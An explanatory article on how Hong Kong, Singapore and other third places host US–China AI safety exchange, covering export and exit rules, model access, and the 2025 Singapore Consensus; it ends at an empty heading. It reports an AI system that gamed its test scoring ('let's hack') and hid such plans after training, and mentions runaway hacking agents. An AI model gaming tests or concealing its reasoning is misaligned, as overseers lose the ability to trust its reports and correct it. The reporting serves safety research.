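# Hong Kong, Singapore and other intermediary venues for AI safety exchange between China and the West

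## Why US–China AI safety exchange moves to third places

Chinese and Western researchers who study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often meet outside both the United States and mainland China. In April 2025, for example, the government of Singapore hosted a meeting where researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing, the American company OpenAI and several state institutes discussed which safety problems most needed work. The priorities they agreed on became the Singapore Consensus. The most powerful AI models come from the United States and China, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The researchers with the most to tell each other therefore worked in those two countries, which made Singapore an odd place to meet on technical grounds.

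AI safety research is technical work on measuring, preventing and containing harm from AI systems. Much of it concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The researchers work at companies, universities and AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test models and study their risks. An intermediary venue is a place or institution outside the main US and mainland Chinese research systems where researchers from both can meet or work. Such venues range from conference halls used for a few days to universities that employ people for decades.

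Diplomats classify these contacts by who takes part. Track 1 is between officials, Track 1.5 includes both officials and private experts, and Track 2 is between private experts only. The Singapore meeting, which had state institutes and company researchers in the same session, comes closest to Track 1.5, though it dealt with science rather than negotiation.

### Why direct contact is difficult

Part of the difficulty is getting Chinese researchers into the United States. A US presidential proclamation of May 2020 barred many Chinese nationals from American graduate schools and laboratories if they had ties to institutions that the US government believes serve the Chinese military. Other Chinese researchers may still wait so long for a visa that they miss the conference they planned to attend.

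Another obstacle is the fear that contact leaks technology. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, among them the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, and said the Chinese government probably knew. The firms, which included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, were accused of using distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Chinese officials called the charge groundless, The Straits Times reported.

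Safety research also attracts this suspicion, because knowing how to find a dangerous ability in a model is uncomfortably close to knowing how to use it. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, proposes that the two countries compare how they organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the fault. But he would have each side withhold its methods for prompting models to disclose sensitive data, as well as specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could add to the danger. Scientists who would have to draw that line mid-conversation in a rival's capital have a fair reason not to go.

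Contact is also politically risky. Even Americans who want more caution tend to describe China as the opponent. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development on safety grounds but also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger". There is similar pressure from Congress. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to push the administration towards strict export controls on high-end AI chips. Chinese officials say that they take AI safety seriously but object to measures that could stop Chinese firms from catching up. A Chinese researcher who endorses such a measure abroad may be seen at home as helping to hold the country back.

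### The official channel

The two governments do talk about AI directly. Their first official dialogue took place in Geneva in 2024, under President Joe Biden, and in Singer's account it made no real progress because the delegations wanted to discuss different things. The Americans sent technical experts to go through the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted an end to American export controls. Geneva was itself a neutral third place, but a venue cannot fix this kind of mismatch once the delegations have arrived.

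Singer thinks the gap has since narrowed. He cites Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute that has built its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the results as similar to his company's. This evidence is limited to one laboratory and one remark, though Clark's position gives the remark weight. Singer would still refuse any trade of "chips for safety", in which Washington eases its export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. The American side had already rejected such a trade in 2024.

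President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, China's lead official on economic relations with the United States, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that its next meeting might follow in two months. He said the United States had also proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* gives the location as Shenzhen and lists the risks Bessent hoped to cover: runaway AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves), non-state actors, and attacks on computer networks. Runaway agents were topical because in July a swarm of some 700 OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging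 Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI.

Trump and Xi confirmed the arrangement in Washington on 25 September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the governments also agreed on the incident channel and faster work towards military crisis communications.

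Analysts disagree about how substantial this channel is. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, describes it as an open line between Bessent and He, with no standing body of technical people behind it. Yang also thinks a hotline is the wrong model. The one that Washington and Moscow installed after the Cuban missile crisis suited nuclear arsenals, which are held by a few states, kept in known places and controlled through a chain of command. Most AI risk has none of these features. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua, is more hopeful. He told The Straits Times that the two sides need not trust each other before setting up a notification system, but only admit that they share vulnerabilities. He said named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures would help to establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Yang and Sun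 could both be right, since even a limited line may clear up a misunderstanding if somebody answers it. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

The two governments may not want the same thing from the dialogue either. At a foreign ministry briefing on 28 September, a reporter suggested to the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, that China had long favoured a broad multilateral programme with ethical guidelines and human control of AI, whereas the new mechanism looked more like the narrow American idea of safety and early warning. Guo replied that China would keep talking through the intergovernmental dialogue but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Sputnik, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*, 2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also placed the September exchange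 within the consultations on economic and trade issues, which leaves it exposed to disputes over tariffs and chips.

Disputes over American restrictions followed. When He, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, held a video call on 6 November, the Chinese side expressed "serious concern" over recent restrictions, and the account in Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) does not mention AI. Four days later, in a speech in New York, Bessent promised that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 12 November, China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) responded that the United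 States was urging cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued new rules against remote access to certain advanced chips, over the objections of two Chinese ministries. One day before the leaders' gathering opened, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

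Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That is broader than Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement, which covered only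 the decision to use nuclear weapons.

It is therefore doubtful that the promised round of the dialogue took place. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* lists both Bessent and He in the delegations, so the two men who run the channel attended the same talks before the deadline. But UDN and KJZZ describe a leaders' meeting with AI as one subject among many, and neither reports a separate session on AI or any exchange of testing methods. Officials may have held such a session quietly.

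If the exchange of testing practice does begin, some of the work that researchers now do in third countries could move to a direct US–China channel. The official channel currently leaves most of these researchers out. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told The Straits Times that private-sector involvement was a missing element, and Singer regards the companies as the foremost experts on the systems in question. The 2026 talks took place in Beijing, New York, Washington and Shenzhen. Ministers preparing for a summit can meet in each other's countries, but a doctoral student from Tsinghua, or an engineer whose employer worries about trade secrets, usually needs a third place.

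### What a venue has to supply

A venue can provide entry for both sides, a host that both accept, funding, a workplace, and continuity between meetings. It may be strong on some of these and lack others entirely.

Entry requires that Chinese and American guests can both get visas in time and that their employers will let them go. The host government controls only its own border. Export rules can still apply to researchers abroad, so people who are allowed to attend may be unable to say very much.

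An acceptable host is a person or body whose invitation neither side has to justify at home. The host also draws up the guest list and the agenda, a role that is easy to undervalue. When the US and Chinese governments met in Geneva in 2024, the city was suitable, but it seems nobody had made them agree beforehand on what the talks were about.

Exchanges need money for small costs such as flights and hotels and larger ones such as salaries and computing. The source of the money can matter as much as the amount, because a grant from a Chinese ministry or an American defence agency may deter many participants.

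Researchers at a conference can agree in an afternoon that somebody should develop better tests for dangerous models. To develop those tests jointly, they need a workplace with desks, employment contracts, computers and permission to run experiments together for months, which a conference cannot offer.

Continuity depends on people who keep the list of names, remember what everyone promised and reconvene the group the following year. The official channel looks weak in this respect because it rests on Bessent and He and on a series of summits, the next of which is due in Miami in December 2026. A change of personnel on either side could force the two governments to start again.

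### Three meanings of neutrality

People often call these venues neutral, which can mean three different things. Legal neutrality means that the territory belongs to neither power and has no alliance with either, as with Switzerland. Equal treatment means that Chinese and American guests get visas on the same terms, have the same time to speak and see the same papers, all of which an outsider can check. Perceived neutrality depends only on how Washington and Beijing judge the venue. It is the least secure of the three, because officials in either capital can change their minds about a place even if nobody there has done anything differently.

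A host must also be seen as neutral to be acceptable. Legal neutrality does not guarantee this, and a host can be seen as neutral without it. Hong Kong has been under Chinese sovereignty since 1997, as a special administrative region with its own courts, currency and immigration controls. Even with this autonomy, it cannot claim legal neutrality between China and the United States. It can claim to treat both sides equally if its universities admit, employ and fund people from each on the same terms. It can also try to be seen as neutral, though Washington is harder to convince than Beijing, which has less reason to distrust a meeting on its own territory.

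## Laws and access rules that follow researchers abroad

A Chinese researcher who goes to Singapore instead of Berkeley avoids the American visa queue and the presidential proclamation of 2020, because both concern entry to the United States. An American who goes there avoids having to explain a trip to Beijing. Both researchers still face most other obstacles in Singapore. American export rules depend on the technology and the recipient's citizenship. Chinese exit rules apply to Chinese citizens whatever their destination, and grants and employment contracts still bind the people who signed them when they travel to any other country.

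### American export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations, the main American controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. Under BIS's *Part 734*, in the text current on 17 August 2026, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". Lawyers call this a deemed export. A release can happen through a conversation, an email or a look at somebody's screen.

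The rule also applies abroad. If someone in Singapore releases controlled American technology to a Chinese citizen, that is a deemed reexport to China and needs the same permission as sending the technology there. A Chinese citizen who has since become a permanent resident of Singapore counts as Singaporean for this purpose. A Singapore institution that may lawfully hold the technology can also share it with some foreign staff whom it has employed for at least a year. One way to meet the conditions is to screen them for "substantive contacts" with countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Regular travel, a home or a salary there all count, and BIS presumes that an employee with such contacts might pass the technology on. A Tsinghua student on a short visit would not be eligible, because the student is not an employee.

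Much of what scientists discuss is outside these controls. The regulations do not apply to published information, or to the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. BIS defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Research can still qualify if no journal accepts the paper, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

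The exemption covers a project's results but not all of its inputs. If an American company lends a team unpublished source code that is subject to the regulations, the code stays subject to them even when the team is free to publish its findings. The exemption also lapses if the researchers accept limits on publication, and applies again only when those limits end. BIS still allows a short delay to protect a patent, and a review by a sponsor to check that the paper doesn't reveal its secrets.

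Safety researchers who find a way around a model's safeguards usually keep it quiet until the developer has fixed the fault, and BIS does not list that kind of delay among the permitted ones. Many such findings may need no licence anyway, because information can be subject to the regulations without requiring one. Still, it is unclear whether an American may describe the method to a Chinese co-author in the few weeks before the fix, and a cautious university lawyer would probably advise against it.

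Restrictions on who may join a team cause a similar problem. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a project loses the exemption if its members have agreed to limits based on citizenship. A sponsor who tries to reduce the risk by asking the team to exclude Chinese participants may therefore bring the whole project under export control.

Exporters need a licence to send specified American goods or technology to foreign organisations on the Entity List. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended the list to affiliates at least half owned by listed organisations, but it later suspended the extension until 10 November 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025).

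### Funders and employers

American research funding comes with conditions that apply wherever the work is done. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, federal agencies must exclude participants in "malign foreign talent recruitment programs" from their research awards. In these programs, a researcher takes foreign money or a foreign post on terms such as hiding it from the American funder. Applicants must also disclose their foreign appointments and support. The act still allows conference talks, publication and open scientific exchange. NASA is under a tighter restriction. Since 2011, Congress has barred it from spending money on bilateral projects with China without specific clearance.

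Employers can be stricter than the law. An engineer at an AI company normally needs permission to discuss an unreleased model with anyone outside the company, whatever their nationality. University staff have more freedom, though the kind of institution matters. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory warns that the fundamental-research exemption does not cover all of its activities, so a postdoc there cannot assume the same freedom as one at UC Berkeley.

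### Chinese rules on people, technology and data

The Chinese government also restricts researchers' travel directly. By May 2026, agencies had begun to require some AI professionals at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, not only for their rank or employer. Prominent university researchers had faced restrictions for years. *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that by September the requirement also covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips.

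These accounts rest on unnamed sources, and nobody has published a list of who needs approval, but they suggest that moving a meeting to a third country would not help every Chinese researcher attend. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States, without banning such trips. Researchers can follow that advice and still attend a meeting in Singapore, unless they need permission for any foreign travel. Officials might grant that permission more readily for a meeting that the Singapore government hosts.

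State Council Order 841, a regulation in force since 15 September 2026, lets the authorities stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules and "may endanger" industrial or technological security. The lawyers 宋 and 管 (2026) stress in *841 号令深度解读* that the order creates no general system of exit approval. But Zhou (2026) writes in *China's new exit and entry regulation* that the technology-related bans have no fixed time limit. Under a separate provision, Chinese citizens who commit offences abroad that endanger national security can lose the right to leave again for six months to three years after they return, according to the rights group HRIC (2026).

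It is hard to judge how officials will use the order. By 6 November, TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that follows export controls, had found no implementing rules or reported cases. The uncertainty may itself deter people from travelling abroad, since a student cannot tell from the words "may endanger" which conversations are safe. Even before the order existed, the authorities had stopped people from leaving, including two co-founders of Manus, an AI firm that had moved from China to Singapore.

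Like the American rules, the technology rules behind Order 841 can apply to joint research. Chinese law treats technology as exported when it leaves through trade, investment or technical cooperation, and ministries keep a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or needs a licence. In 2020 they added recommendation systems that use data analysis to personalise what people see. A Chinese researcher who brings a company's unpublished code to a joint project therefore has much the same problem as an American who does so.

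Anyone who sends what the government classes as "important data" out of mainland China must first pass an official security assessment, and separate requirements can apply to personal information. Provisions issued in March 2024 exempt data that comes from academic cooperation if it contains neither important data nor personal information. A set of test questions written for a joint study should qualify easily, but records of real users talking to a Chinese chatbot probably would not.

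### Who may use the models

American AI companies also restrict who can use their products. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), and Google does not offer its Gemini models in the mainland. Anthropic restricts access by ownership as well as location. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations from using its models, wherever they operate, if they are controlled by an organisation in an unsupported region such as China. This includes any entity more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. The rule is particularly relevant to Singapore, where Chinese firms had used a growing number of subsidiaries to obtain American technology, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder.

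Anthropic wrote this rule for companies and organisations, not for individuals of a given nationality, so a Chinese citizen on the staff of a Singapore university is not obviously excluded. Tsinghua's status is less clear because it is a public university under the Chinese state. It is also unclear whether a Tsinghua student visiting another institution counts as a member of Tsinghua or of the host.

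Anthropic's 2025 notice does not mention Hong Kong, but both Anthropic and OpenAI have left the city off their published lists of supported places. In July 2024 OpenAI began to block software connections from territories not on its list. Some Hong Kong universities have instead reached OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service. Companies revise these lists and their terms for resellers, so a project may lose access partway through.

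The American government can cut off access too. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend use of the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone instead of sorting customers by nationality. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June in a letter covering deemed exports and deemed reexports as well as ordinary ones (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)).

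According to Anthropic, the government issued that order because it was concerned about a possible way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards against certain cybersecurity uses. This should worry anyone planning joint safety work, because researchers who test safeguards look for such methods. A team with foreign members could find a serious flaw, report it responsibly and then lose access to the model as a result.

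If one partner cannot use a model, the other can run the tests and send back the results. This works for a fixed list of questions but poorly for red teaming, because a tester who reads an odd answer needs to follow it up at once. The partners can avoid the problem by testing a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are free for anyone to download. In January 2025 BIS introduced a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but left out published weights (Mondaq, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, 2025). BIS removed that control in November 2026. However, results from open-weight models may reveal little about closed models with different safeguards.

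### A joint test in Singapore

Suppose a Tsinghua doctoral student, an American postdoc from Berkeley and a researcher at a Singapore university plan to work together in Singapore for four months. They want to know how often a frontier model gives dangerous help when a user keeps pressing it.

Since February 2024, Chinese citizens have been able to visit Singapore for up to 30 days without a visa, and the host can sponsor a pass for a longer stay. A doctoral student must still be able to leave China. Students seem less likely than laboratory heads to need special approval to leave, but a student who also works for a leading AI company might need it.

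Model access is better than in Beijing but no better than in Berkeley. The host can open an account in a supported country, but a careful host would first ask for the developer's written permission for the student to use it. The team needs to contact the developer anyway, because standard terms of service tend to forbid attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. If the developer refuses, the team can test an open-weight model together and leave the closed one to the postdoc and the host.

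Computing is a small problem at this scale. A closed model runs on the developer's own machines, so the team needs little more than laptops. An open-weight model might need eight Nvidia H100 chips. The rule on remote access to chips, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence for new shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, except to recipients with US headquarters, which must report monthly (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). It also requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so eight would use about 1 per cent of that threshold.

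The student's university does not obviously count as a company under the rule either, but the rule may still cause delays. Suppliers now have to check who a data centre's customers are and who owns them, and chips already installed can come under the rule if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An operator that wants to keep its supply of chips may ask awkward questions about a user from Tsinghua or decline the booking.

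Meeting in Singapore does little to simplify the handling of data. If the three write their own test questions and publish them, neither government has much reason to object. If the student brings records from a Chinese company, Chinese data rules apply when the records leave the mainland. If the postdoc brings controlled American code, carrying it to Singapore is an export, and showing it to the student is a deemed reexport to China. The simplest precaution is for everyone to bring only published material.

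The American exemption depends on the terms researchers accept, not on where they work, so publication is no easier in Singapore than in Berkeley. Researchers should refuse any clause that gives a developer a veto over publication. They may have to accept a delay while the developer repairs what they find. If so, they should set an end date and take legal advice about who sees the details in the meantime.

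After entry, a Singapore host helps most with funding. It can pay for flights, rooms and computing without using American grants for a Tsinghua student or Chinese grants for an American postdoc. The postdoc may still have to report the Singapore money to a US funder, but it is much easier to explain than a Chinese stipend.

### The same project in Hong Kong and Abu Dhabi

The student would still be subject to Chinese exit rules when travelling to Hong Kong. The mainland's exit and entry law counts a trip there as leaving, so an exit ban covers it too, and data sent from the mainland to Hong Kong still crosses a regulated boundary. Officials may be more relaxed about a researcher who stays on Chinese territory, but the law does not require them to be.

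Moving to Hong Kong makes the American restrictions worse. Washington ended Hong Kong's separate trade status in 2020, so export rules now treat it as part of China. Bringing controlled technology there would be an export to China even if the postdoc showed it to no one, whereas in Singapore the concern is showing it to the student. New advanced chips need a licence on the same terms as for the mainland, although since January 2026 BIS has considered applications for certain chips case by case instead of presuming refusal (BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). The team may also be unable to open an account with the model's developer. It would do best to test open-weight models on machines the university already owns. A US funder may also scrutinise a Hong Kong stipend more closely than a Singaporean one.

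As a venue, Abu Dhabi is closer to Singapore. It lies outside Chinese jurisdiction, both guests can enter without much trouble, and the large American developers serve the United Arab Emirates. Showing controlled technology to the student there is still a deemed reexport to China. The main difference is that new advanced chips for the Emirates need a licence unless the transaction involves only entities that the US government has approved in advance (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). The host should therefore find out who owns the machines before it promises the team time on them. The host's staff may also come from many countries, and the deemed-reexport rule treats each nationality as a separate destination.

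### What researchers can still share

Researchers can still do a good deal without a licence despite these rules. Under American law, they may discuss published methods with anyone. They may also send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a foreign co-author if they intend to make it public on acceptance. Talks at a conference open to the interested public count as publication. Work on technical standards is also exempt if it involves less sensitive technology and the participants intend to publish the standard. This exemption could help researchers agree on how to test models.

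Private meetings get less protection. A closed session for 40 invited guests is not open to the interested public, so speaking there does not by itself count as publishing. But speakers can keep to papers that are already out, and participants can still usefully debate which published test is the most misleading or which risks deserve more work.

This is why meetings are easier to sustain than joint laboratories. People at a meeting can work from public material, and they need only one trip and no shared computers. A joint laboratory needs unpublished code, access to closed models and large numbers of chips, all of which both governments and the companies guard. It also needs researchers who can travel back and forth for years, and the Chinese researchers most worth inviting may be the least able to promise that.

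## How the 2025 Singapore meeting agreed on research priorities

American and Chinese technology rules mostly do not restrict short meetings, but the organisers of Singapore's April 2025 meeting faced a political difficulty. In February, at an AI summit in Paris, the United States and Britain had refused to sign a joint declaration. *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust* (The Star, 2025) reports that the summit also disappointed many safety researchers, because the French hosts largely passed over the dangers of AI to concentrate on its economic promise. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped to organise the Singapore meeting, said in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* (Davies, 2025) that Paris had left a false impression that people did not agree about AI safety.

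### From draft to publication

The Singapore government held its first conference on AI in December 2023, where experts chose 12 questions about the future of the technology. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, organised the second, called the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*.

Eight academics planned the meeting, and Teo (2025) thanked each of them by name in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*. Tegmark, at MIT, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Dawn Song, at the University of California, Berkeley, work in the United States. Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj work in Canada, and Luke Ong works in Singapore. Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin work in China, both at Tsinghua. Xue is a public policy scholar who advises the Chinese government on AI,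 and Zhang is a former president of the internet company Baidu. Neither the United States nor China had a majority on the committee, and none of its members worked for a government or an AI company.

Before the meeting, the committee sent its guests a consultation draft that drew on existing research agendas and on the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on AI risks that Bengio chaired and 33 governments backed. Experts from both sides had already been through much of this material. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, count China and the United States among the 30 countries behind the interim edition of May 2024.

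The meeting was held on 26 April, a convenient date because the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main academic conferences on machine learning, had brought some 8,500 people to Singapore. ICLR attendees from institutions such as Tsinghua and OpenAI already had flights, hotels and an ordinary professional reason to be in the city, so their employers only had to agree to one more day.

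More than 100 people from universities, companies and governments discussed the draft at the meeting, and the writers revised it afterwards. The finished text appeared on 8 May, 12 days after the meeting, according to Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

### What the organisers left out

The Consensus covers technical research and excludes policy, so participants did not have to take a view on export controls, who should be allowed to build the largest models, or whether anyone should slow down. The draft had set the subject before the meeting began, which had not happened at the official talks in Geneva.

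Contributors also took part as individuals, without committing their employers or governments. A Tsinghua professor who put his name to the Consensus was giving a scientific opinion and could defend it as one at home. The Paris declaration, by contrast, needed governments to sign it, so two refusals were enough to make the summit look like a failure.

The Consensus does not present its definitions as authoritative. Arguments over words can easily use up a one-day meeting, especially when some of the guests speak Chinese, in which *anquan* means both safety and security. The Consensus covers both senses by treating safe AI as trustworthy, reliable and secure. Researchers also define "alignment" in several incompatible ways. Many of these definitions refer to an AI system's goals and values, but scientists still largely do not know whether today's systems have coherent goals. The contributors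 therefore used a working definition, that AI behaves as intended, which people can accept whether they reject the idea of machine values or consider it their main concern.

Factual disagreements among experts could be turned into research questions. The Consensus does this with loss of control, in which an AI system comes to operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. It quotes the International AI Safety Report, which found that some experts considered this implausible within the next several years and others considered it likely. The Consensus also repeats the common view in early 2025 that existing systems were not capable of it. Pessimists and sceptics can both want better estimates of the probability, sceptics perhaps to show that the fear is exaggerated.

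### The three research areas

The Consensus sorts its research problems into risk assessment, development and control. These categories overlap, and much of the work on testing could go under any of them.

Risk assessment estimates how much harm a system could do and how likely that harm is. This is difficult partly because a test may show how good a model is at taking tests but little about how it will behave in use. Current tests are also often too imprecise to compare two systems fairly. Better measurement would let developers work with smaller safety margins, which should appeal to companies that find safety expensive.

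Another problem is measuring how much a model adds to what people can already do. Researchers can run an "uplift study", in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. If both groups do equally well, the model has added little danger, even if its answers look alarming. For harms that have not yet happened, the Consensus recommends methods from nuclear safety and aircraft control, such as working out the chains of events that could lead to an accident.

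Development means building systems that behave as intended from the start. As in other safety engineering, engineers specify what they want, build it and check the result. Writing the specification is harder than it sounds. The Consensus describes an AI system that had to write programs and found weaknesses in how its work was scored. It wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning and produced programs that passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to stop making such plans, it learned to hide them.

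Models with published weights raise a different problem, because anyone who downloads one can train it further. A few dozen training steps on harmful data can often undo the safeguards, and developers cannot recall a model once people have copied it. This concerns both countries, since Chinese and American companies have released such models.

The contributors also suggest building systems that lack one of three properties that would make them hard to control: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one narrow field but has no autonomy, while a robotic lawnmower is autonomous but has little generality or intelligence. Neither is hard to control. A developer might therefore make a very capable system safer by restricting it to one subject, or by letting it advise but not act.

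Control deals with systems after their release. It includes ways to monitor what a system does, intervene or shut it down when something goes wrong, and keep humans in charge of systems more capable than today's. It also covers tracking AI systems across society and helping institutions recover from accidents and misuse.

### What rivals can afford to share

Researchers may agree that a problem is important but still not want a rival's help with it. The Consensus therefore identifies "areas of mutual interest", in which research lowers a risk that rivals share and gives away little competitive advantage. It compares this to aviation, where competing aircraft manufacturers voluntarily share data about accidents. The areas include recording serious AI incidents, studying how well companies' risk management works, and some testing for dangerous abilities. For example, a country that finds that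 a new model could help criminals has reason to warn its rival, because the criminals may strike in either country.

Tegmark made a commercial version of this argument to Davies, saying that the companies wanted to share their safety concerns and did not have to share their "secret sauce".

The comparison with aviation makes AI incidents look a little easier to report than they are. A plane crash is hard to hide, and an international convention requires states to investigate serious ones. But an AI company may be the only party that knows its model has failed. A crash report also does little to help a competitor build a better airliner, whereas a full account of an AI incident might explain how to get dangerous help from a model.

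Bucknall and colleagues examined the problem more closely in a paper that appeared in the same month as the meeting and that the Consensus cites. Several people, among them Bengio, Sören Mindermann and Fazl Barez, are authors of both. The paper identifies four things a government might fear from joint safety research:

- The work could advance AI in general. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them both safer and more capable.
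- It could help the rival more than it helps the government's own side.
- It could reveal secrets about something other than AI, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure.
- A partner could misuse its access, for instance by planting a back door in shared software.

On these grounds, the paper judges that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on verification (ways to check claims about AI) and protocols (shared written procedures). It rates cooperation on shared infrastructure and evaluations as harder, but does not advise against trying. All its authors listed Western affiliations, so it is probably a better guide to Washington's fears than to Beijing's.

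Sharing of this kind has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries were safer if neither had an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

#### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a level of danger at which a developer should intervene, for example by delaying a model's release. Bucknall and colleagues treat thresholds as protocols. People who draft a protocol mostly write down what both sides already know, so they have little to leak. Each country also has existing work to contribute, as several frontier developers had published safety frameworks by 2025, and leading Chinese developers had signed safety commitments released by a think tank under China's industry ministry.

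Thresholds therefore do well on the test while they remain general. Deciding whether a particular model has crossed one is harder. If the threshold concerns help with biological weapons, the two sides need comparable tests of their models, and the best tests may be secret. Someone must also decide how much danger is acceptable, a political question of the kind the organisers had kept out of the meeting. Bucknall and colleagues warn that, for this reason, protocols could become more politicised than other research and lose some scientific rigour.

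#### Verification mechanisms

Verification has two meanings in this literature. In the Consensus it usually means checking that a system meets its specification. Bucknall and colleagues use it more broadly, to include checking another party's claim, such as a government's statement of how much computing went into a model. The Consensus touches on this broader meaning in discussing tools built into chips, which might one day help check compliance with international agreements.

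Checking a declared fact does well on the test because the inspector confirms what the other side has already said and needs to learn little else. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, member states could fly over each other's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. An AI inspector might still see too much, such as a data centre's security arrangements, and a partner who helped design the verification system could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws in them.

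Much of this technology does not exist yet. Methods for proving that software behaves correctly do not work on language models, and methods for checking how computing power is used are at an early stage. That may make joint work easier for now, since neither side has much to protect.

#### Secure evaluation infrastructure

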